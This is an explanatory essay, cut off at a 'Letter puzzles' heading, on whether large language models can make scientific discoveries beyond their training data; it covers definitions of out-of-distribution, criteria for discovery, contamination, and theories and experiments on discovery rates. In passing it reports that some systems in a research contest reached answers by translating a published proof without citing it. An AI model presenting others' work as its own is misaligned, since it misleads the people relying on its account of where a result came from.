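# Can large language models make scientific discoveries beyond their training data? The arguments and the evidence on transfer

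## What would count as a discovery outside the training distribution?

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of existing writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting which piece comes next. In 2026, models of this kind settled several famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, and scientists now use them to propose and analyse experiments. People disagree about what such results show. Critics hold that a system built to imitate text can only return or blend that text, while others point to the new results. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the words "discovery" and "distribution" in different senses.

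### How a model is trained and run

Training happens in stages. Most companies publish little about them, so the clearest account comes from an open project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models released with every dataset and intermediate version.

In pretraining, the network processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, academic papers and other sources. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. A shorter phase on 100 billion tokens adds more mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The result is a base model. Its training distribution is the range of documents it was trained on and how often each kind appears. A method found in only one thesis is part of that distribution, but makes up far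 less of it than a method found on a million pages.

Next the developers tune the base model on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries answers and the ones that score well become more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, describes one process that generates answers and another that updates the weights on them. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answers. People choose the problems, but the answers come from the model and change as it improves, so the training distribution can come to include solutions that no person wrote. Training data can also include text written by other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, with a cut-off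 date of June 2026.

A model's weights stay fixed during use, but it can still write out long reasoning before it answers, search for documents and run code, and whatever it retrieves or computes becomes part of its input. The situation can also differ from those in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, counts the form of interaction, the goal and the scoring rule as parts of the distribution. On that view, a month-long project may be far outside the distribution for a model trained on exam questions, even if the training data included every fact the project needs.

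### Four ways to be out-of-distribution

"Out-of-distribution" means unlike the training data, but the term is vague unless one specifies in what respect. For example, 46 × 35 = 1,610 may be missing from the training data even if many other multiplication problems are in it.

A problem can be new only in its wording. For example, a question might ask how many people can sit in a hall with 46 rows of 35 seats, when the training data already contains the same numbers and method.

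A problem can be new because it combines skills the model has only met separately. Suppose a model has met times tables and column addition, but never the two together. To multiply 46 by 35, it must work out 46 × 5 = 230 and 46 × 30 = 1,380, then add them to get 1,610. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of this type. In one, the model trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, on finding the roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

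The problem can be longer or harder than those in the training data. Multiplying two-digit numbers takes four single-digit products, while multiplying fifteen-digit numbers takes 225 and involves many more carries. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy through eight-digit multiplication, smaller models collapsed at four digits, and every model failed at fifteen. Accuracy falls with length even in addition. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding numbers of up to 100 digits and writing only the answer. Many of the errors occurred where a column summed to 9 or 10, just below or at the threshold for a carry. If a model gets each such column wrong independently with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and *n* = 100, that probability is 37%.

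Finally, the rule or concept can be new. In base seven, the same digits, 46 × 35, stand for thirty-four times twenty-six, and the product is written 2402. Anyone who multiplies as if in base ten gets it wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 in the same way, to separate command of the rule from familiarity with the usual answers. Base seven is already in textbooks, so a method that nobody has yet found would be a stronger case. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba noticed that this kind of multiplication needs only three smaller products instead of four. For 46 × 35 in base ten, they are 4 × 3 = 12, 6 × 5 = 30, and (4 + 6) × (3 + 5) = 80. Subtracting the first two from the third gives 38, and 1,200 + 380 + 30 = 1,610. The saving compounds on long numbers, and the method refuted Andrey Kolmogorov's conjecture that nothing could do fundamentally better than the schoolbook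 method. A model trained only on earlier mathematics that found Karatsuba's method would have made a discovery by almost anyone's standard.

How hard these shifts are depends on how the model is run. Bie and colleagues found that the one system that could execute code held up far better on long sums, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying its output. The limit on reasoning tokens also matters. The model in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) solved 0.2% of five-digit products in base seven within 2,048 tokens and 75% within 8,192, so failure at one limit is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

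### Why the boundary is not sharp

For a small network trained on a single dataset, it is possible to know what falls outside the training distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained only on simple machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, so any typo is out-of-distribution. No such guarantee exists for a model whose training data cover most published text, which is why *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary "blurry". Every open research problem shares its vocabulary and many of its methods with the existing literature, which usually also contains closely related problems but lacks something needed to solve this one. For example, a new cancer drug would rely on decades of known cell biology and still be new.

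A cutoff date is a clearer way to separate new discoveries from the training data. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests training a model only on mathematics up to some year and comparing its discoveries with what people found later. Testing an ordinary model on problems solved after its cutoff date is easier but less reliable, because partial or closely related results often circulate for years before the solution and may be in the training data.

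### Four conditions for a discovery

A result is a discovery by a model if it is true, previously unknown, and of some importance, and if the credit belongs to the system rather than its users. Experts disagree about all four conditions.

Truth looks like the easiest criterion to test, at least where a checker, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a laboratory experiment, can tell right answers from wrong ones. But the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs of 2026 do not meet this standard. Their objection concerns what counts as a proof and gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

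A result that seems new may already be in the literature. In October 2025 GPT-5 was briefly credited with solving ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes a correction from Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems. He said the model had found papers, unknown to him, that already contained the solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Erdős problem 397, which also received an AI proof, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 olympiad selection test. A literature search can't prove that no earlier solution exists. For problem 728, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) can report only that a volunteer with a record of finding earlier solutions found none. A result may also be only partly new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a contest on unpublished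 research problems in which some systems reached the answer by translating a published proof, including its notation, without citing it.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. If the olympiad solution was absent from the model's training data, then solving problem 397 was a discovery for the model, but the result was not new to mathematics. The first kind of novelty bears on whether models can exceed their training data, although scientific credit goes to the second.

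The importance of a discovery is partly a matter of taste. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, points out that anyone can chain known facts into a correct new one, and that what a field finds interesting depends partly on fashion and notions of beauty. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, made headlines in 2026, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* remarks that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. RAND's author doubted that an indisputable example would come soon. The Riemann hypothesis has since provided one whose importance is indisputable. The commentary also set a higher standard, under which a discovery must offer a new concept that people can grasp and build on, as they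 did with natural selection. A correct proof does not necessarily meet that standard.

On whether an AI can be credited with a discovery, Duede and Friedman propose in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that discovery is success in revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. They dispute the view of some philosophers that a discoverer needs competence in the field, insight into the limits of that competence, and broad knowledge of the domain. If machines lack these, science could advance a long way through AI without any discoveries taking place, which Duede and Friedman find hard to accept. Their counterexample is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered the pulsar in 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, when she noticed a recurring signal on a radio telescope's chart that she could not explain. The farmers who struck the Terracotta Army while digging a well don't meet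 the proposed definition, because they neither revealed nor bridged a gap in knowledge. A language model did bridge one when it wrote and improved rules for packing items into bins until one rule beat the standard methods.

The Bell Burnell case is persuasive against the demand for competence, but Duede and Friedman's positive proposal is less convincing. They exclude calculators because these only speed up the search for answers that people could in principle reach, but people could in principle have written the packing rule too.

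Working scientists tend to ask, more practically, what would be missing without a given contributor. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would give a system substantive credit if it produced the essential idea and the decisive test, and if the discovery would probably not have happened otherwise. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) applies a similar standard to a software project and finds that the AI agent falls short, because it did most of the work but the supervising physicist made every decisive judgment. In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), the mathematician Guo treats AI purely as a tool and credits people with whatever standard AI tools could not reproduce. Settling such questions requires a full record of prompts and interventions, but *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that researchers who expect less credit for AI-assisted theorems have a reason to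 hide the assistance.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

New results also differ in how far they depart from earlier work, which is usually described using Boden's scale. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style of thinking. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules of a style of thinking. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, which allowed benzene to be a ring and opened up a branch of chemistry.

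Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurry, because even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before. She also holds that the vast majority of what leading scientists do is exploratory. A machine incapable of transformation could therefore still do a great deal of science.

In 2009 Margaret Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest kind for computers, because they lacked the knowledge needed to tell an apt combination from a pointless one. Pretraining has since supplied much of that knowledge. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) accordingly accepted that models might manage combination and exploration, but ruled out transformation under the training methods of the time, because a model relies only on the distribution it learned from. That premise is weaker for a model trained by reinforcement learning on its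 own answers. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects that the whole scale is outdated because it was designed around a human creator. That objection matters for judging minds, but the scale still works for sorting results by their distance from earlier ideas.

The distinction between exploration, combination and transformation also lines up roughly with the senses of "out-of-distribution". Sun and colleagues based their tests on it, using harder instances for exploration, problems that require joining skills for combination, and problems that defeat the familiar strategy for transformation. After further training, their 2025-era models improved notably on the harder instances, only a little on problems that required joining skills, and hardly at all on those that needed a new strategy.

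### Contamination and transfer

All such tests assume that the answers were not in the training data. A test is contaminated when the training data contain its answers or close relatives of them. Exact copies are easy to search for, but some still slip through. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of one logic test, word for word, in Olmo 3's RL data (the Olmo team has since corrected this). Semantic duplicates are harder to find. These training items have the same underlying logic as a test item but different wording, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one for every problem in a basic programming test and for 76% of the problems in a harder one. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

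When the team mixed in duplicates at a realistic rate, about four items in 10,000, accuracy on a test of multistep reasoning rose by 10 to 11 points, even on questions that had no duplicate. In the larger fine-tuning experiments, scores on related tests mostly did not change. One of those tests was so hard for Olmo 3 that the model scored near chance throughout, so a gain could hardly have shown up. Contamination can also distort studies of training. Ettinger and colleagues note that when the evaluation has leaked into earlier training data, RL with meaningless rewards can appear to work as well as RL with correct ones.

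The related tests looked for transfer, a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. Transfer can be positive or negative, and it matters for discovery because developers direct RL at tasks that a program can check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent coding model, explains that every prompt in its RL data has an unambiguous automatic check, which avoids the noise of using a second model to judge the answers. Mathematics and code can be checked this way, but no test suite exists for choosing a question worth asking, noticing that a measurement looks odd, or deciding which of two theories deserves a year of laboratory time. If training on checkable problems also improves performance on these tasks, success in mathematics suggests that similar progress will follow elsewhere in science. Otherwise, models could keep proving theorems while humans still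 did most other research.

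## Does learning to imitate text rule out finding something new and true?

Some critics offer three arguments that a system trained to imitate existing text could not, in principle, produce anything both new and true, but none of them rules out discovery. One concerns imitation itself, another geometry, and the third statistics. The statistical argument deserves a close look because researchers have turned it into a theory of how often a model should make discoveries, and have tested it.

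### Sutton's argument from imitation

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, made the argument from imitation in a 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery". According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he noted that generative models learn from huge numbers of examples and produce outputs that resemble them. He argued that the quality of a good output usually comes from the examples, and that a model cannot evaluate the parts of an output that are truly new. On factual questions, people call such outputs hallucinations. Sutton compared this to an old joke about research whose good parts aren't novel and whose novel parts aren't good.

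This argument treats discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system produces different options, tests them, and keeps the ones that work. Sutton sees the same pattern in biological evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning. Generative models produce variation but mostly lack evaluation. If a model writes ten conjectures and one is true and important, but neither the model nor anyone else tests them, there is no basis for keeping that one over the other nine.

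Evaluation can come from a person, such as a user who picks the best of several generated images, or from a clear goal, such as checkmate, a formally valid proof or a program that runs. Sutton therefore considers these systems capable of true discovery: AlphaGo and AlphaZero in board games, AlphaFold in protein structure, AlphaProof in mathematics, GT Sophy in simulated racing, and Claude Code in programming. Claude Code is a language model that edits programs, runs them and checks whether they work. He criticizes only what he calls "ordinary" generative AI, which does not evaluate its own output while it runs.

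That exemption covers many systems, because RL with verifiable rewards adds evaluation during training, and a proof checker or test suite adds it during use. The critique applies in full only to something like a base model that answers once, with nobody checking the answer. It is harder to say whether it applies to a model that writes out an attempt, looks for mistakes in it and starts again, all without outside help. Such a model may only be imitating the way people check their work, but its checks still select for correct answers if they reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

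An earlier interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), raised a different complaint. As the host summarised it, language models cannot learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will be enough without a new architecture. The 2026 talk returned to this point and argued that a learning system should keep renewing its structure instead of training once. A model with fixed weights does not absorb what it finds, but a result can still survive in a file, a library of proved lemmas or a published paper, as most results in human science do. Fixed weights seem a more serious handicap for a research programme that takes years and builds up skills nobody writes down.

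When examples follow a rule, a model that learns the rule can go beyond them without guessing at random. The main weakness in the argument from imitation is that it assumes otherwise. If a model has learned how to multiply but has never seen 46 × 35, its answer of 1,610 will be new relative to the training data and correct, and not by luck. Models must do something like this in practice. There are about 8 quadrillion ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, roughly a thousand times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data. No training set could contain more than a small fraction of their products, yet frontier models have multiplied eight-digit numbers correctly more than half the time.

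The example shows that imitation can produce statements that are both new and true, contrary to the argument, although nobody would call one more product a discovery. It doesn't show how far this ability extends. Every theorem follows from axioms by known rules of inference, so a model that had mastered those rules could in principle reach theorems that nobody has proved. Finding the right sequence of steps is still hard, and a new scientific concept may not follow from existing rules at all. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably models learn rules rather than familiar cases.

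Random novelty is also a less serious problem than the joke implies. In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that human creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention", meaning that people produce ideas without knowing beforehand which will succeed, then keep the ones that do. If Campbell was right, scientists also produce many bad new ideas, and their advantage is in how well they pick out the good ones.

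### The convex hull argument

The geometric argument is an attempt to define "beyond the data" exactly. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) hold that language models only interpolate and cannot be relied on for any task outside the convex hull of their training data.

To define a convex hull, one first represents each training example as a list of *d* numbers, which makes it a point in a space with *d* dimensions. The hull of the points *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ is the set of all their weighted averages:

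λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + … + λₙ*x*ₙ, where every weight λ is at least 0 and the weights sum to 1.

In the strict geometric sense, a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates when the point lies outside. For points on a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

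Kimuya and colleagues say that a task lies beyond a model's "Novelty Horizon" if it requires an output outside the hull, depends on causal relations that the correlations in the training data do not capture, or concerns theories, measurements or events that became available only after the cut-off date. They predict that performance declines gently inside the horizon and collapses beyond it, and that larger models, more data and better prompts will not help.

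The hull is less useful in a space with many dimensions, because almost every new point lies outside it. A new point is outside if any one of its coordinates is larger than in every training point, or smaller than in every training point. With 1,000 training points drawn from the same source as the new one, the chance of this is 2 in 1,001 for a single coordinate. With 1,000 independent coordinates, the chance that it happens for at least one is 86%. The full chance of being outside the hull is higher still, because a point can be outside without being extreme on any single coordinate.

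*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) supports this point with an exact result for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the training set's convex hull unless the set contains more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points, nearly twice the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Language models represent each token with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and for 512 dimensions the formula gives about 2 × 10⁷⁴ points.

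Real data have more structure than points spread evenly through a ball, but Balestriero and colleagues found that this structure helps keep new examples inside the hull only if the data lie in a flat subspace with few dimensions. Even for points along a single curve, the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve winds through. They also tested photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, after a trained image-recognition network had turned each one into 512 numbers. Using 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Networks of this kind still recognise new photographs well, whereas they would fail on almost all of them if leaving the hull caused a collapse. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already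 concluded that in high dimensions a model has to extrapolate even when the test data come from the training distribution.

In a reply to this result, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) examined the last hidden layer of typical networks and found that most test examples there did fall inside the hull of the training examples. But other measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than whether an example lay inside the hull. This supports a weaker version of the critics' claim, that networks may well do best near what they have seen, but with no sharp cutoff. Closeness also depends on how the network represents its data, so two problems that look unrelated on the page may end up close together once a model has learned what they have in common.

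The hull is even harder to interpret for text. One way to encode passages of a fixed length is to write, at each position, a 1 for the word there and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Averaging different passages gives fractions wherever they differ, so no passage is an average of others. Under this encoding, every passage missing from the training data is outside the hull, even a trivial rewording, and a model that writes any new passage has already gone beyond the supposed limit. Under another encoding, the same passage may be inside. Kimuya and colleagues allow for several encodings but choose none, and they assert without measurement that their test case lies outside the hull.

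Their condition about dates does not depend on geometry, but it rules out too much. On a plain reading, it places any proof that nobody had found before the cut-off date beyond the horizon. Models have since produced such proofs. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. A defender could answer that the horizon marks only what a model can do reliably, but people also make discoveries only occasionally.

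### The diode experiment

Kimuya and colleagues also ran an experiment using measurements from an earlier laboratory study of short circuits, in which a network of three diodes (components that conduct mainly in one direction) protected the circuit. They asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to write a program to generate similar data. The model received only the nominal voltages and currents in one version, and the full procedure as well in the other, including the diodes, the current sensor and the averaging of 10,000 readings. In a parallel test, the model wrote out the numbers directly.

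The invented data were far from the real ones. For the 2.5-volt circuit, the laboratory measured an average of 0.91 volts and 8.5 amperes across the short. Without the procedure, the model's program produced 2.5 volts and 50 amperes, which is about 16 times the measured power. With the procedure, it produced 0.05 volts and 4.9 amperes, and the currents included implausibly extreme values. The noise was also wrong. In the laboratory, consecutive voltage readings had a correlation of 0.47, because real sensors respond slowly. In the data produced without the procedure, the correlation was 0.05, close to that of independent random numbers.

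The result that Kimuya and colleagues consider most striking is much weaker. By Ohm's law, resistance is voltage divided by current. In the model's data, the stated resistance matched that ratio to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, a computer's rounding error, while the typical mismatch in the laboratory data was about 0.006 ohms. They call the match physically impossible and take it as proof that the model did not treat voltage and current as separate, noisy measurements. But the prompt asked for "computed" resistance and told the model to compute it correctly. Dividing one column by the other gives a perfect match, however noisy and independent the two columns are. According to the paper's own commentary, the program adds separate noise to voltage and current and then divides one by the other.

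The standard of comparison also has problems. Kimuya and colleagues judge the model's data partly by how well it fits a modified version of Ohm's law that accounts for the diodes. The modified law fits the invented data very badly, but it also predicts the real voltages slightly worse than guessing their average every time. They attribute the poor fit to the real voltages to noise and the circuit's nearly linear behaviour. Even so, the law is a poor test of which data are physically authentic.

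The experiment shows that one model wrote a poor simulation of an unfamiliar circuit, which is a real limitation for engineers who rely on synthetic data but little evidence about discovery. The exact voltage across a short depends on things like the resistance of a particular wire and its contacts, which nobody can work out from a description. A physicist who had to invent the readings would also get them wrong. Scientists make discoveries by taking real measurements and finding what explains them. A fairer test would give the model the laboratory data, without the modified law, and ask it to find a law that fits and to predict the next measurement. Kimuya and colleagues expect that a link to a circuit simulator would help a model with familiar components but not where the right equations are unknown, a claim their experiment does not test.

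### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

The statistical argument is about facts that have to be observed, such as the resistance of one particular wire. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, from systematic ones, such as which of two numbers is larger. A rule settles systematic facts, and they see no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong. No rule settles arbitrary facts, so a model can only guess at those it has not seen.

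The argument begins with the facts missing from the training data. If a model trains on 10,000 documents that each state one fact, the missing mass is the probability that the next document states a fact found in none of them. It can be estimated without seeing the next document, by taking each document out of the collection in turn and checking whether its fact appears in the others. The fact will be absent exactly when it occurred only once. So if 2,000 facts occur exactly once, the monofact rate is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2, and about 20% of further documents should state a new fact. This method is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with 10,000 documents, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the true value with 95% probability.

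The argument also uses calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, one groups statements by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if the probability it gives each statement equals the average frequency with which the statements in that group appear in documents. The calibration error ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much probability one would have to move to make the two match.

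If a fifth of real documents state unseen facts, a well-calibrated model should also put roughly a fifth of its probability on statements it has not seen. Kalai and Vempala assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Nearly all of that fifth then goes to falsehoods. In the form that Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues use in their 2026 study of discovery, the bound is

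chance of a false statement ≥ μ̂ − CE − 3e^(−*m*)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*N*).

Here μ̂ is the monofact rate, CE the calibration error, *N* the number of documents and δ the chance that the bound fails, while *m* measures how rare true statements are among all possible ones. With μ̂ = 0.2, CE = 0.03, *N* = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and truths so rare that the term with *m* is negligible, the right-hand side is 0.2 − 0.03 − 0.054, or about 0.12, so at least 12% of what the model states would be false. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, note that the theory also predicts the rate of false statements itself, which should be close to the missing mass as long as the model is calibrated.

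A model does not have to be calibrated. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately made models overconfident about facts they had learned well, which reduced their hallucinations. The drawback is that such a model also generates fewer new statements.

Under the original theory's assumptions, a model has almost no chance of making a discovery, meaning a true statement that was absent from its training data. The same holds for any method of learning from those documents, including a human reader's, because the theory assumes that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, which leaves no reason to try one before another. That assumption doesn't hold in science. A chemist who knows thousands of compounds can tell that some untested formulas are far more plausible than others.

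### A theory of discovery rates

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu et al., 2026) starts from this objection and divides all possible statements into three groups. The first group consists of statements that appear in the training data. The second, the frontier, consists of statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. The probability that a frontier statement is true, given the training data, is at least α and at most β. The third group consists of arbitrary statements, nearly all of them false, which the data give no reason to believe.

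This leads to what they call the discovery–hallucination exchange rate. Let γ be the average probability that a frontier statement from the model is true, weighted by how often the model produces each statement. For every false frontier statement, we should expect γ/(1 − γ) true ones. Because γ lies between α and β, this ratio lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, we should expect at least one discovery for every nine false conjectures and at most one for every false conjecture. A model that kept to safer conjectures would have a better ratio, but its discoveries would be smaller steps from what people already know.

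If each conjecture in a set has a one-in-ten chance of being true on the available evidence, then almost by definition about nine in ten will be false, whether a language model or a human scientist makes them. False conjectures do harm only when someone presents them as established, though the word "hallucination" makes them sound like a defect of language models.

The two main theorems bound how often discoveries happen. Let *D* be the expected probability that a single statement drawn from the model is a discovery. With probability at least 1 − δ in each case,

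*D* ≤ β(μ̂ + CE + √(3 ln(3/δ)/*N*))

*D* ≥ α(1 − ρ)(μ̂ − CE − 3e^(−*m*)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*N*)).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | number of training documents | 10,000 |
| μ̂ | monofact rate | 0.2 |
| CE | calibration error | 0.03 |
| δ | chance that the bound fails | 0.05 |
| α | lowest probability that a frontier statement is true | 0.1 |
| β | highest probability that a frontier statement is true | 0.5 |
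| ρ | share of the model's unseen statements that fall off the frontier | 0.5 |
| *m* | how rare true statements are compared with arbitrary ones | large, so its term is negligible |

The upper bound is the most probability that the model could put on the frontier, multiplied by the highest chance that a statement there is true. In the example the square root is 0.035, so the upper bound is (0.2 + 0.03 + 0.035) × 0.5, or about 0.13. The lower bound starts from the least probability that the model could put on unseen statements, which is 0.2 − 0.03 − 0.054 = 0.116. Half of that falls on the frontier, where at least a tenth of the statements are true, so the lower bound is about 0.006. Between about 6 and 130 of every thousand statements should therefore be discoveries.

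In Kalai and Vempala's theory, a high monofact rate means more hallucination. Here it also means more discovery, because it suggests that the training data do not cover the whole subject.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. Each document must contain exactly one statement, and every statement in the training data must be true, which is not the case for web text. If statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them, no group may contain both frontier statements and statements from the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows α or β for a real science. Much depends on these values, since the ceiling in the example is more than 20 times the floor. The ceiling is also less useful for a badly calibrated model. If the calibration error in the example were 0.8 instead of 0.03, the formula would give a ceiling above 0.5, which is no stricter than β alone.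 RL rewards correct answers rather than calibrated ones, so the models people use for research may be badly calibrated.

Mathematics does not fit the scheme well either. Uzunoglu and colleagues count a statement as obvious if the training data nearly settle whether it is true, and they group obvious statements with what is already known. But published axioms settle every theorem that follows from them, however hard the proof is to find. By this standard, Fermat's Last Theorem was obvious for decades before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The theory describes uncertainty that more data would remove, whereas the difficulty in mathematics is mostly the reasoning. The theory fits sciences such as chemistry and biology better, and the experiments come from those fields.

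### The materials and genomics experiments

In the materials experiment, a model had to give the exact formula of a compound it had not seen. It was given the chemical elements, some target properties, and the positions of the atoms in the crystal with their identities removed. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The two models tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b, are open-weight and have cut-off dates in mid-2024.

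The team counted a combination of elements as a monofact if it appeared in just one training example. They varied the monofact rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 while keeping the number of examples the same. Each model trained first on 10,000 examples containing only formulas, then on 4,000 more with worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 5.

Both models made more discoveries as the monofact rate rose, after each stage of training. After the second stage, with 16 attempts per item, gpt-oss-20b recovered 21.3% of formulas at a rate of 0, 22.5% at 0.5 and 27.8% at 1. A longer reasoning budget raised the scores, but the trend remained.

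The genomics experiment used 200-letter stretches of DNA that regulate gene activity. Each model was given a sequence and a desired change in activity in three types of human cell, and had to identify the single edit that produced that change in laboratory measurements. A sequence counted as a monofact if no other training example shared more than 150 letters with it. Both models again found more of the right edits as the monofact rate rose.

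In both experiments, "discovery" means finding an answer that was, in Boden's terms, new to the model but not to history, since researchers had already recorded every right answer. The model also received a lot of help. In the materials task, it was given the atom positions of the compound it had to name. In one training example, the 36 positions revealed how many atoms the formula had to account for. When the team removed the structure, the score at a monofact rate of 1 fell from 27.8% to 20.6%. The difference between training sets remained, however. Raising the monofact rate from 0 to 1 added 6.7 points without the structure and 6.5 with it. Scoring was also strict, since a different compound with the right properties counted as a failure.

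Training sets with more monofacts usually cover more combinations of elements, so this variety might explain the gain. To check, the team built sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations. At a monofact rate of 0, each combination appeared twice. At 0.4, 4,000 combinations appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. The number of discoveries still increased with the monofact rate.

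It is less clear that discoveries increased for the reason the theory gives. According to the theorems, more monofacts make a model say more new things, which produces both more discoveries and more falsehoods. Gpt-oss-20b did this on held-out materials from the 2024 copy. On the 2025 test materials, 98% to 99% of its answers were new at every monofact rate, so extra monofacts barely changed the amount of novelty but made the new answers more accurate. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the later materials contain a considerably different mix of elements, and that the ceiling need not hold when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. The main result, on the later materials, therefore supports the practical advice to include rare cases more than it supports the theorems.

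Two further tests show that the effect is fragile. When the model trained on the same second-stage examples three or five times instead of once, its calibration error rose with the monofact rate and the trend disappeared. This agrees with the theory, in which calibration error lowers the floor. The team also trained models on one science and tested them on another. Rare examples did not teach these models a general ability to discover things. A model trained only on the DNA task did much worse on materials, and the monofact rate of its DNA examples made no difference. When the team added the DNA examples to training on materials, a higher monofact rate generally helped, though unevenly, and at a rate of 1 the mixture did slightly better than materials alone.

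### One attempt and many

Both bounds apply to a single statement drawn from the model. Researchers who have a checker can draw repeatedly, and in the materials experiment 16 attempts found substantially more of the right formulas than one did. Even at the floor in the worked example, where each draw has a 0.006 chance of being a discovery, 500 independent draws have a 95% chance of containing at least one. A checker would still have to find it, which is the evaluation step in Sutton's account and the step that search methods are built around.

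The time it takes to check statements then matters more than the rate of discovery. At the floor, 116 of every thousand statements are new and about 6 of those are true, so a checker has to reject around 19 new falsehoods for each discovery. A program can do that in seconds if the statements are formal proofs, but it could take months if somebody has to synthesise a compound to test each one.

The bounds are also averages over everything a model might output. The chance of a particular discovery, such as a proof of a given conjecture, may be far smaller than 0.006, or zero, and we can't determine which from any theorem about the average.

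## What happens when test problems are moved away from the training data?

Researchers can see most clearly how far a model can go beyond its training data when they control both the training and the test. They have done this with letter puzzles and simulated solar systems, and the models often failed after small changes to the test problems. Only the developers know what a commercial model trained on, so outside testers write problems with altered laws of physics or invent new games. On the best-known set of these games, top scores rose from under 1% to 100% during 2026.

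### Letter puzzles

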